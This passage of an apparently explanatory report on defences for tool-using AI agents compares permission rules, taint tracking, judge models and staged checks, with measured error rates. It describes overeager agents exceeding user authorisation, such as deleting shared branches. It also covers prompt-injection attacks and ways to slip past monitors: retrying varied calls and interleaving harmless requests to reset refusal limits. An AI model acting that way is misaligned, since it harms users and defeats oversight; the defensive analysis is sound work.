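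Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, an agent entirely under the attacker's control, and checked whether the rules still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. With four recent models writing the rules, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for an allowlist of tool names. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, where the attacks misused tools the task needed. There Sapien ruled out 64.6% of attacks and the allowlist 32.4%.

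Sapien's rules also fix the order of calls, yet its agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no rules. This seems at odds with Shavit's finding that ordering rules greatly reduce task completion. The difference is probably due in part to Sapien running live. Its agents could read the rules before acting and received a reason for each refusal, whereas agents in a replay cannot try again. Sapien's models were also newer. Ordering rules may therefore reduce task completion less in practice than Shavit's table suggests, provided the agent knows the rules.

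A lot also depends on how well the rules fit the task. Sharma and colleagues measured the share of unneeded calls that several defences would allow, weighted by the harm each call could do. Progent and AC4A, which both have a model write access rules for each task, scored 10.3% and 11.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules. Progent did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed, while AC4A lowered the completion rate by 35 percentage points. Progent's rules were still too loose on the rent task, where they allowed the correct change to 1,200 but would also have allowed a change to 0.01.

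### Rules outside the model and warnings inside it

The main alternative to a reference monitor is to make the model itself resist planted text. Developers can add a warning to its instructions or use *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared these in-prompt defences with four monitors of increasing strictness on 13 tasks of their own. The strictest monitor permits only the particular calls a task authorises and stops confidential data from leaving.

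With that monitor in place, the smaller of two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attack attempts and the larger in 84%, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%, respectively. Adding a warning to the prompt barely changed how often the smaller model followed the attacker's instructions (from 67% to 65%), but it helped the larger model more (from 86% to 55%). Spotlighting combined with a model prompted to detect attacks did much better than the warning. With the larger model, this combination stopped every attack, while the monitor let some through.

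These results need some discounting. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, small models from 2024 that are far weaker than those most agents run on now, so we can infer little about current agents from how often these models obeyed attackers. The attack texts were fixed in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the detector. The strictest monitor's permissions also matched the list of authorised calls that the experimenters used for scoring, which guaranteed some of its success. The kind of protection each defence gave carries over better than the rates. The in-prompt results changed a great deal from one model to the other, while every attack that passed the monitor came from a single task out of 13.

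The quality of a monitor's code also matters a great deal. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 working variants of their attacks, many with disguised arguments, and counted how many each of the four monitors would admit. An allowlist of tools admitted 27, simple argument checks 18, hardened argument checks 6 and the strictest monitor 1. A simple check might accept any email domain that ends in the company's name, including a lookalike with extra letters in front. It might also approve any file path that begins in a permitted folder, even if the path then leads out of that folder.

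When real models proposed the calls, the simple and hardened checks performed about equally (with the larger model, they admitted 21% and 22% of attacks), because the models didn't disguise their arguments. A developer who tests only with ordinary planted text could easily ship the weaker version without noticing.

### Taint tracking

The rules so far concern the call itself, while taint tracking also considers where the agent's information came from. Code labels data as it arrives, copies the labels to anything derived from that data, and checks them before each call. In step 4 of Shavit's audit, "taint" refers only to text from calls that have already failed a check.

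Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version called FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub and can post public comments. An attacker files a report containing instructions for the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a reply.

1. The bug report enters the context with the labels "untrusted" and "public".
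2. The agent obeys and reads the secrets file. That call may run, but its result carries the label "private", and so the whole context now counts as both untrusted and private.
3. The agent tries to post a comment. The rule for comments accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the call or asks the user.

If the planted instruction had been to overwrite a file instead, FIDES would have blocked the call because the file-writing tool doesn't accept calls from an untrusted context. These checks don't depend on the model recognising the attack.

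Labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some email. One message, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Code labels each message with the people who may read it and takes the overlap: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. If both messages are in the agent's context when it writes a reply to Marco, it can't send the reply unless a person approves it.

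The drawback of labelling the whole context is that once an untrusted bug report comes in, everything the agent does afterwards counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report. In the rent task, the agent must read the landlord's notice to learn the new amount, so a strict rule would refuse the correct payment along with the attacker's. CaMeL, a system that tracks where each argument came from, did refuse the correct rent change in tests by Sharma and colleagues, probably for this reason. FIDES can also be too permissive, because it treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it.

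A finer method would follow individual pieces of text and taint only the calls they influence. This works well in ordinary programs, where code can follow a value as it moves from one memory location to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a language model breaks this tracking. It can paraphrase the text, so that no words match. It can let the text decide which tool to call without copying any of it into the arguments. Or it can save the text to memory and use it days later in another session, as in Chu's hypothetical refund attack.

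NeuroTaint, a system from Cai and colleagues, looks for similar meanings as well as similar words, and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call without the suspect text. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real cases found, while a baseline modelled on FIDES scored 0.52. But NeuroTaint works from logs after the run has finished, so it can only explain an attack, not prevent it. For a check that must finish before the call, the coarse label on the whole context is still mostly the practical choice.

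### A permitted tool with harmful but permitted arguments

In the test by Aljumaily and colleagues, all 14 attacks that got past the strictest monitor came from one task. The agent had to report the status of a pressure reading, and planted text instructed it to write a false report. The user had asked for a report, so the call was authorised, and only its content was wrong. More argument checking wouldn't have helped, because a rule would have needed data on the actual pressure to detect the false report.

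The same gap accounts for most of the attacks that Sapien doesn't stop. Tiffany and colleagues attribute 82% of the remaining AgentDojo attacks and 84% of those on Toolathlon to questions of meaning that code can't decide. One of the attacker goals they wrote for Toolathlon is to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire, in a summary of interview feedback that the user requested. Their worst-case method may overstate how common such attacks are in practice, since it assumes that planted text fools every model that checks the content. Also, over a third of the successful AgentDojo attacks only required the agent to say a particular sentence, which involves no tool call.

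Some harmful arguments are easier to deal with than free text. *ToolFence* (2026) considers an agent that reads a file and then makes a payment, while an attacker's message supplies a different account number. A rule can require the account number to come from the file. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) extends this by recording which sources may set each argument, so that a review can suggest a location but can't set it. Even a trusted source can supply a value for the wrong purpose, so *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also requires the user's request to authorise the value, but it doesn't cover harmful text sent to an authorised destination.

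Tying a value to its source is safe only if the source can be trusted. If an attacker can rewrite the landlord's notice, the false rent comes from the document the user named. Sapien has the same problem when a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It writes rules for the listed tasks only after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules.

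Rules also work best on narrow tools. A rule for a payment tool can check the recipient and the amount, but a tool that runs Python takes a whole program as its single argument, and that program could do almost anything. For this reason, Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's Python tool in their tests and made Sapien restrict which shell commands the agent could run.

Finally, these systems mostly assume that tools and their descriptions can be trusted. Shavit's audit relies on the tool catalogue, so a poisoned description could mislead the model that writes the graph. Sapien assumes that every tool does what its documentation says, an assumption that postmark-mcp violated.

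## Having a second model judge a call before it runs

Some calls are harmful only because the user meant something else, which a fixed rule can't detect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against deleting shared branches would have stopped this command, but it would also block deletions that a user had explicitly requested.

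A *judge model* is a second language model that decides whether a proposed call may run. It reads the call, the user's request and a policy written in plain language. Builders usually run it after fixed rules that settle the clear cases. OpenAI (2026) runs its own coding agent, Codex, under a network policy that allows listed domains, blocks others such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A judge handles the approval requests and can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

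The judge's policy greatly affects the results. Sharma and colleagues also applied their harm-weighted measure of unneeded calls to two judges, both running on Claude Sonnet 5. Permission Assistant, which predicts whether the user would permit a call, allowed 8.1% of unneeded calls, weighted by harm. Claude Code's judge, which checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, allowed 30.1%. But Permission Assistant lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for Claude Code's judge. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of live runs used different agents and Claude Code's judge checked only the calls its agent proposed.

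In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might take "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's message overrides a block only if it describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" counts but "clean up the repo" does not. For a few kinds of action, such as sending private data outside, the judge is supposed to refuse even if the user asks.

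### What the judge sees

Anything the judge reads could contain an attacker's text, so some builders show it very little. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a judge Google built for Chrome's agent. One model reads web pages and plans the next action. The critic, a separate model, then checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. A variant checks whether a new site is relevant before the agent opens it.

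Parker claims that web content can't poison the critic *directly*. It may still do so indirectly, because a hijacked agent chooses the action the critic judges. If the metadata includes text the agent is about to type, an attacker could make the agent type that the user has already approved the purchase. Parker gives no error rates for the critic.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, give their judge more to work with. It reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and a structured history, which lists each earlier tool call with its arguments and a short summary or status of the result. It never receives the raw web page or email. It then applies three checks in order:

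1. *Suitability*: does the agent's assigned role permit this tool?
2. *Taint*: does the call serve the user's request, or a legitimate step towards it? Despite the name, the judge decides this from meaning and does not track labels on data.
3. *Integrity*: do the arguments match the people, targets and limits in the request or the history?

In the rent task from the previous section, the judge should reject the attacker's change to the Spotify payment, because the user asked only about rent. The correct change is harder to confirm, because the judge can verify the new rent only if the summary of the landlord's notice includes it, and a summary that detailed might also carry planted text.

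With GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest AgentDojo attack from 45.1% to 0.7%. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks with or without AgentVisor. The other six attack texts succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence, so the results against them are weak evidence of how well the judge works.

Ying and colleagues also wrote attack texts aimed at the judge, such as an instruction to ignore the security check. When the judge could read outside content, it blocked so many legitimate calls that agents completed only 54% of the users' tasks. When it was isolated from that content, agents completed 87% and no attack succeeded. This is good evidence for hiding outside text from the judge, but it is a lenient test of the isolated judge because the attack text never reached it. A harder attack would lead the agent to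 write a harmful call that looks like part of the task.

In Anthropic's March design, Claude Code's judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the agent's text because the agent might talk the judge into a bad decision, for instance by claiming to own the thing it wants to delete. Hostile content usually enters through tool results, and Anthropic argues that the judge rarely needs them. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", the judge doesn't see the file, but it can still tell from the tool call that sending passwords to an outside address goes against the user's intent.

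Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the judge also read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and that the agent's framing is less likely to sway the judge. When the judge read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had clearly asked for. The set of real overeager actions had only 52 examples, so small differences between the designs could be due to chance.

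Hiding tool results from the judge prevents it from checking where an argument came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. It also can't check a report against the data behind it, so it would have no basis for stopping the false pressure report in the test by Aljumaily and colleagues.

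Anthropic has since added ordinary code that supplies some of the missing facts. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a repository, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the judge the result. Another check determines whether uploaded code would go to a public or private destination. These checks give the judge facts about its surroundings without exposing it to whole pages of outside text. Anthropic's documentation also describes a way for operators to attach their own notes to a tool result.

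The added context seems to have helped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which the safety firm Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

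The judge's remaining inputs also need protection, because it treats the user's messages as authority. When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, Claude Code's judge allowed every call they tried. That may be reasonable when the user wrote the message. But when an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, and everything the second agent does looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, but that review can only add a warning to the results. The judge also reads a file of project instructions, CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can edit that file can influence it.

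OpenAI gives its judge more information. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex judge, it typically receives the user's messages, the tool calls, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Because it receives tool results, this judge could trace job abc123 to the query that returned it, but text planted in those results can also reach it. Anthropic's comparison tested a different judge with a different policy, so it doesn't show that OpenAI made the wrong choice.

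### Which calls reach the judge

Judging a call delays it, so builders let many calls through without review. Codex's Auto-review, for example, considers only actions that would leave the sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands inside the sandbox, but it has no network access. If it needs more access, it asks for approval, and the judge model decides in place of a person.

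*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The proportions depend on how an operator sets up the sandbox, so another company might see many more reviews.

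These figures describe how often the judge interrupts work, but not how well it detects harm. On real requests that users had approved, the judge agreed 99.1% of the time. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough false positive rate, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases:

| Synthetic test | Harmful actions denied | Miss rate |
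|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection: all categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The 99.3% covers only three categories of attack, and the result for all categories appears in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the judge mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, some test labels were too strict. Still, an operator worried about deleted or altered data should plan around the 90.2%, because an attacker can choose the category.

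These rates apply only to actions that reach the judge. If 80% of harmful actions had to leave the sandbox and the judge caught 90% of those, it would catch 72% of all harmful actions. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and a model hiding its intentions could either write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the judge doesn't review actions.

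Codex relies partly on a third-party tool's labels to decide whether a call needs approval, and a malicious server can falsify those labels. An operator can close this gap by requiring approval for every tool on an untrusted server.

Claude Code's judge skips most edits to files inside the project folder, which leaves a gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge on infrastructure tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the judge. The gap mattered most in clean-up tasks, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents edited the files that record the system's state, which could have much the same effect as running the command.

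Across all the tasks, the system missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. When Ji and colleagues counted only actions the judge had seen, the system still missed 70.3%, so sending the judge every file edit would not have solved the problem. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But the results show that a judge asked to infer consent performs badly when the request leaves the scope open.

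An edit inside the project can also cause harm later, for example by changing an automated script so that it leaks a password the next time it runs. Claude Code's judge reviews such changes when the agent commits or uploads them. This catches some harmful edits without a review of each one, but it doesn't help if the user runs the altered script before the review.

### Screening what tools return

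Hiding tool results protects the judge but not the agent, which still has to read them. Anthropic and Google therefore add a separate check on returned content. In Claude Code, a probe scans files, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. Chrome's response is stronger, according to Parker, because its classifier can stop actions based on a flagged page. The classifier checks every page the agent sees while the planning model works out the next step, and running the two in parallel should hide much of the classifier's delay.

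The choice between warning and stopping depends partly on how often the check raises a false alarm. Ying and colleagues compared AgentVisor with other defences, including a small classifier that ended the task whenever it detected an injection. With this classifier, the agent completed 40% of ordinary tasks, down from 85%. Chrome stops actions without necessarily abandoning the whole task, so a false alarm there may be less disruptive. A mistaken warning is less disruptive still, because the agent keeps the content and can carry on, but a warning protects the user only if the agent heeds it. Neither Parker nor Anthropic reports error rates for the content check on its own.

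Anthropic argues that the two checks reinforce each other, because an attack has to get past the probe, influence the agent, and then produce a call that looks safe and authorised to a judge that never saw the planted text. This helps most against attacks that look suspicious at one of those points. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes an attack that might not look suspicious at any of them. A third-party package includes instructions to fetch some model files with a given command before running its tests. The command runs a second package, which steals the user's data.

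Both the note and the command look like ordinary setup, so the probe has little to flag in the note and the judge has little reason to block the command. A stricter policy could block every package that the project hasn't already declared, but it would also block legitimate packages and miss a malicious one that the project had declared. The evidence of the attack is in the second package's code, which neither check has to read to do its job.

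### What happens after a refusal

Ending the task whenever the judge refuses a call wastes work if the agent could have finished another way. Ying and colleagues found that agents under indirect attack completed 13% of their users' tasks when AgentVisor only blocked bad calls, and 67% when it returned an error that the agent could correct. The error includes the failed check, a reason, constraints such as "only summarize", and a reminder of the legitimate goal.

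The agent then gets one chance to revise the call, and the revised call runs without a second check. In the formal description of the method, the agent writes its revision from the user's request, the structured history and the error, without the raw outside content, which should reduce the risk that planted text still influences it. A second round of correction raised task completion only from 73.2% to 74.5% and left attack success unchanged at 1.7%, while latency rose by 45%. A builder whose agent still has the raw outside content in its context during the revision should probably check the revised call as well.

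Anthropic calls Claude Code's approach *deny-and-continue*. The agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. The judge still reviews any later call that needs review. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. Codex works similarly, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

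Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances to find a call that the judge will miss. If the judge misses 10% of harmful calls and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful call gets through is 27% after 3 attempts, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. Real errors are not independent, so repeating an identical call would succeed less often than this. An agent that varies its calls could come closer to these figures, so the number of refusals needs a limit.

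Claude Code pauses automatic approval after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and asks the user to decide. Codex stops its current turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A limit on consecutive refusals is easy to avoid on its own. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count, so an agent could put a harmless request between two harmful ones. Chrome's agent can also hand control back to the user after repeated failures, but Parker doesn't say how many.

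These limits work best when someone is available to take over. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An operator who wants the run to stop has to arrange that separately, for example by having their own software count the notifications that Claude Code can send after each refusal.

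Builders also have to decide how much to tell the agent about why a call was blocked. Codex returns the judge's reasons, which can help an uncompromised agent find an alternative but might show a hijacked one what to disguise. In most sessions, Claude Code gives only the name of the rule behind the block, such as "Data Exfiltration". Trębacz and colleagues monitor the agent for attempts to game the judge.

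A call blocked because the judge failed to answer needs different handling from one the judge rejected. Claude Code blocks a call if the judge returns no usable verdict, so a fault can interrupt the agent but doesn't let an unreviewed action through. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

Users sometimes need to overrule the judge. In Codex, a user can approve a single retry of one denied action. The judge reviews the action again, taking the approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite.

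A user can also tighten the policy during a conversation, for example by telling Claude Code not to upload any code. The judge then blocks uploads until the user lifts the restriction. But the judge rereads the restriction from the conversation at each check, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long conversation. For a restriction that must hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that blocks the call before it reaches the judge.

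## Running checks in stages, cheap ones first

Running a cheap check first saves time and money because only some calls go on to the more expensive check, but it also changes the error rates. The direction of the change depends on whether the expensive check examines the calls the cheap one flagged or the calls it passed.

### Two ways to combine two checks

Suppose a check that uses little compute flags a share f₁ of harmless calls and misses a share m₁ of harmful ones. A check that uses more compute has the corresponding rates f₂ and m₂.

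In the first arrangement, *both checks must object*. The costlier check sees only the calls that the cheap one flagged, and it can release them. The system blocks a harmless call only if both checks flag it, so the combined false positive rate is

F = f₁ × f₂

A harmful call gets through if the cheap check passes it, or if the cheap check flags it and the costlier one releases it. The combined miss rate is

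M = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

In the second arrangement, *either check may block*. The cheap check refuses what it flags, and the costlier check examines everything else. The formulas change places:

M = m₁ × m₂

F = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

Suppose a lightweight check has 10% false positives and 5% misses, and a heavier one has 5% false positives and 10% misses. If a call is blocked only when both object, false positives fall to 0.5% but misses rise to 14.5%. If either check can block a call alone, misses fall to 0.5% but false positives rise to 14.5%. Only the first arrangement greatly reduces how often the heavier check runs, because most calls are harmless and a decent lightweight check passes them.

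These formulas are exact if f₂ and m₂ are the second check's error rates on the calls that reach it. Builders often know only its rates across all calls. Using those rates assumes that the two checks make errors independently, so a harmless call wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless call to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, both checks will often flag a legitimate but odd-looking command.

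When both checks must object to block a call, shared errors mean that false positives fall and misses rise by less than the formula predicts. The same is true of the fall in misses and the rise in false positives when either check can block. If both checks make exactly the same mistakes, the second one changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, reports a case close to this in answer grading. Even with ideal thresholds, pairing a fast model with a larger one gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the better of the two, because the larger model made mistakes in the same places.

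### Claude Code's tiers and their error rates

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a judge model replaces the user's approval, requires both checks to object. In the design that Anthropic published on 25 March 2026, a call can pass through four steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own "always allow" rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the judge.
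2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a filter, including shell commands, web fetches and outside tools. The judge model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the same input with an instruction to reason carefully. This verdict decides.

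Anthropic measured the filter alone and then the filter followed by reasoning:

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts flags on harmless calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it releases about 95% of the false alarms. The filter catches 93.4% of overeager actions and the whole sequence catches 83%, so the reasoning step releases about 11% of the overeager actions it receives (10.4 / 93.4). The same calculation gives 4% for the synthetic leaks. These calculations don't assume that the two steps are independent, which would be a poor assumption because they share a model and nearly all of a prompt.

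Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful calls are. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are harmful. The filter alone would stop about nine of them and roughly 850 harmless calls. The filter and reasoning step together would stop about eight harmful calls and 40 harmless ones. Most users would accept missing one more harmful call, since few would keep a tool that refused one harmless command in twelve. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards.

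The 17% is also imprecise, because 9 misses in 52 actions give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% release rate is based on five or six actions. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs. It probably also understates the filter's miss rate, because Anthropic tuned the filter on these same 52 actions. The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a tighter interval, about 4% to 7%, but a command that sends credentials to a stranger's server is easier to judge than one that goes slightly beyond what the user agreed to.

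These rates describe only the judge, so they leave out any harmful action that steps 1 and 2 let through. Those steps act as an earlier check, and the infrastructure tests by Ji and colleagues showed that they also miss some harmful actions.

### What has changed in auto mode since March

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes much the same order, with user rules first, then reads and project edits, then the judge. The default judge is now Claude Sonnet 5 rather than Sonnet 4.6, which the March version used, and in many sessions the review runs on the server as part of the agent's own model requests. Auto mode also exempts fewer calls. Changes to certain protected files go to the judge even if a user's rule would allow them, and the agent's first attempt to read a file outside the project folder prompts the user.

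In the first step, a narrow rule might still allow a command based on its opening words, and a destructive option later in the command would then run without review. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands, so nearly all of these commands go to the judge.

The documentation describes a single review and doesn't mention the one-token filter, so the March error rates may no longer describe the system that people use. The newer figures cover the judge as a whole. In Anthropic's test of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937, a miss rate of 11%. In Apollo Research's test, the miss rate fell to 7%. Neither test used the 52 overeager actions, so the lower figures aren't evidence that auto mode has become better at catching that kind of action.

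### A reviewer that rarely releases anything

Shavit's *guardian*, a reasoning model that runs after the intent-graph audit, also reviews only flagged calls, but it releases them far less readily. It reads the user's request, the graph, the earlier calls without their results, the flagged call and the audit's reason for flagging it. It can also evaluate short Python expressions, for example to test whether a recipient appears in the request. If it gives no usable answer, the flag stands. The median review takes 3.6 seconds.

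Shavit tried the guardian behind three versions of the audit:

| Version of the audit | Harmless flagged calls released | Harmful flagged calls released | Harmless tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 23 of 73 (32%) | 1 of 238 | 40.8% → 34.2% |
| Full audit, own-data reads exempt | 9 of 41 (22%) | 0 of 242 | 32.9% → 27.6% |
| Allowlist and argument limits, own-data reads exempt | 7 of 28 (25%) | 0 of 226 | 27.6% → 21.1% |

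The one harmful call that the guardian released was an email search that could also have served the user's task. The three rows share most of their decisions, so they aren't three separate tests. A result of 0 of 226 is also compatible with a true release rate of up to 1.7%.

A simple rule exempting reads of the user's own data removed 32 of the full audit's 73 false flags without calling a model, while the guardian removed 23. The guardian released a smaller share of the flags that remained after the exemption, probably because the exemption had already removed many of the easy ones.

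Shavit's preferred design, in the last row, depends on a reviewer to sort the flagged calls correctly, and the guardian gets only part of the way. With it in place, 21.1% of harmless tasks still contain a flagged call, and attack success stays at 5.3%. (Shavit ran the guardian on one of the three sets of generated graphs, so these figures differ a little from the averages given earlier for the audit.)

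The guardian clears about a quarter of false alarms and almost no attacks, whereas Claude Code's reasoning step clears 95% of false alarms and 11% of overeager actions. Part of the difference is that the guardian isn't given tool results, so it can't confirm that an address came from the user's contacts, and it tends to keep the flag when unsure. The tests also differ, because Shavit's harmful calls came from one fixed attack text used on an older model and usually had little to do with the user's request, while an overeager action is close to what the user wanted.

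No one has yet attacked the guardian directly, though an attacker can influence the call arguments it reads. Shavit also tried a live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but the agent ignored the planted text in all 20 runs, so the audit and the guardian had nothing to stop.

### Testing the independence assumption

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) reports error rates for several judges, separately and in pairs, so the formulas can be compared with real errors. The test set had 457 malicious and 464 harmless tool calls, all synthetic, in Chinese and in machine-translated English. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that runs locally, judged every call. In each pair, a second model judged the calls that Qwen3.5-9B flagged, and the pair blocked a call only if both models judged it malicious. Ge calculated the pairs' error rates afterwards from each model's recorded verdicts.

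The predictions in this table come from putting each judge's separate rates into the formulas for checks that must both object:

| Second judge, language | False positives: predicted | False positives: observed | Misses: predicted | Misses: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 1.1% | 1.9% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 2.9% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chinese | 3.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
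| Qwen2.5-14B, English | 4.8% | 9.7% | 6.4% | 5.3% |

False positives occurred at about twice the predicted rate and misses at slightly less than their predicted rate, which is consistent with the judges sharing mistakes. Multiplying two published false positive rates is therefore likely to give a figure noticeably lower than the actual combined rate.

This pair is a less convincing example of putting a fast check first. On the Chinese calls, the pair cut false positives to 1.9%, from 34.1% for Qwen3.5-9B alone, but GPT-4o-mini alone had 3.2% and missed slightly fewer attacks (7.0% against the pair's 8.1%). Most of the gain came from using the better judge. Qwen3.5-9B was also slower, with a median of 2.0 seconds per call against GPT-4o-mini's 1.0. Limiting the length of its answers cut this to 0.3 seconds with almost no loss of detection, so it could serve as a fast filter, but Ge's figures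 for the pairs use the slow setting.

Ge also calculates what the error rates would mean if only 1% of calls were malicious. On the Chinese calls, 2.8% of the calls Qwen3.5-9B blocked would be real attacks. Adding GPT-4o-mini would raise that to 33%, which still leaves about two false alarms for every attack stopped.

Requiring both judges to object also helps an attacker, who needs to fool only one of them. Ge wrote 30 calls designed to evade the judges, some of which falsely claimed authority for the action. GPT-4o-mini stopped 50% of them and Qwen3.5-9B 63%, so the pair could have stopped at most half.

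### When either check may block

*AgentTrust* (2026) uses the other arrangement, in which a rule engine blocks some actions outright and a judge model reviews all the rest. Adding the judge cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% on the developers' own benchmark but raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. On an independent benchmark, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false positives rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. The judge objected to routine commands written in an unusual way, partly because it had no information about the project's policies or whether the environment was live. The developers had expected the combination to beat the rules on every measure.

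MCP-Guard, which Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, tested on tool descriptions, has three stages. Text patterns reject obvious attacks. A neural detector, trained on examples from the same benchmark, scores what remains. A language model then answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and if it is unsure, the detector's score decides. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

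| Stages in use | Malicious items missed, of 432 | Harmless items flagged, of 621 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 264 | 4 |
| Neural detector | 28 | 14 |
| Patterns and detector | 26 | 17 |
| All three, with GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 40 |
| All three, average of eight language models | 7 | 103 |

The patterns and the detector miss many of the same attacks. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss about 17 attacks, but they miss 26. The patterns catch 39% of all attacks, but only 2 of the 28 that the detector misses. Their false positives hardly overlap, so the combined total of 17 is close to the sum of their separate counts, 4 and 14.

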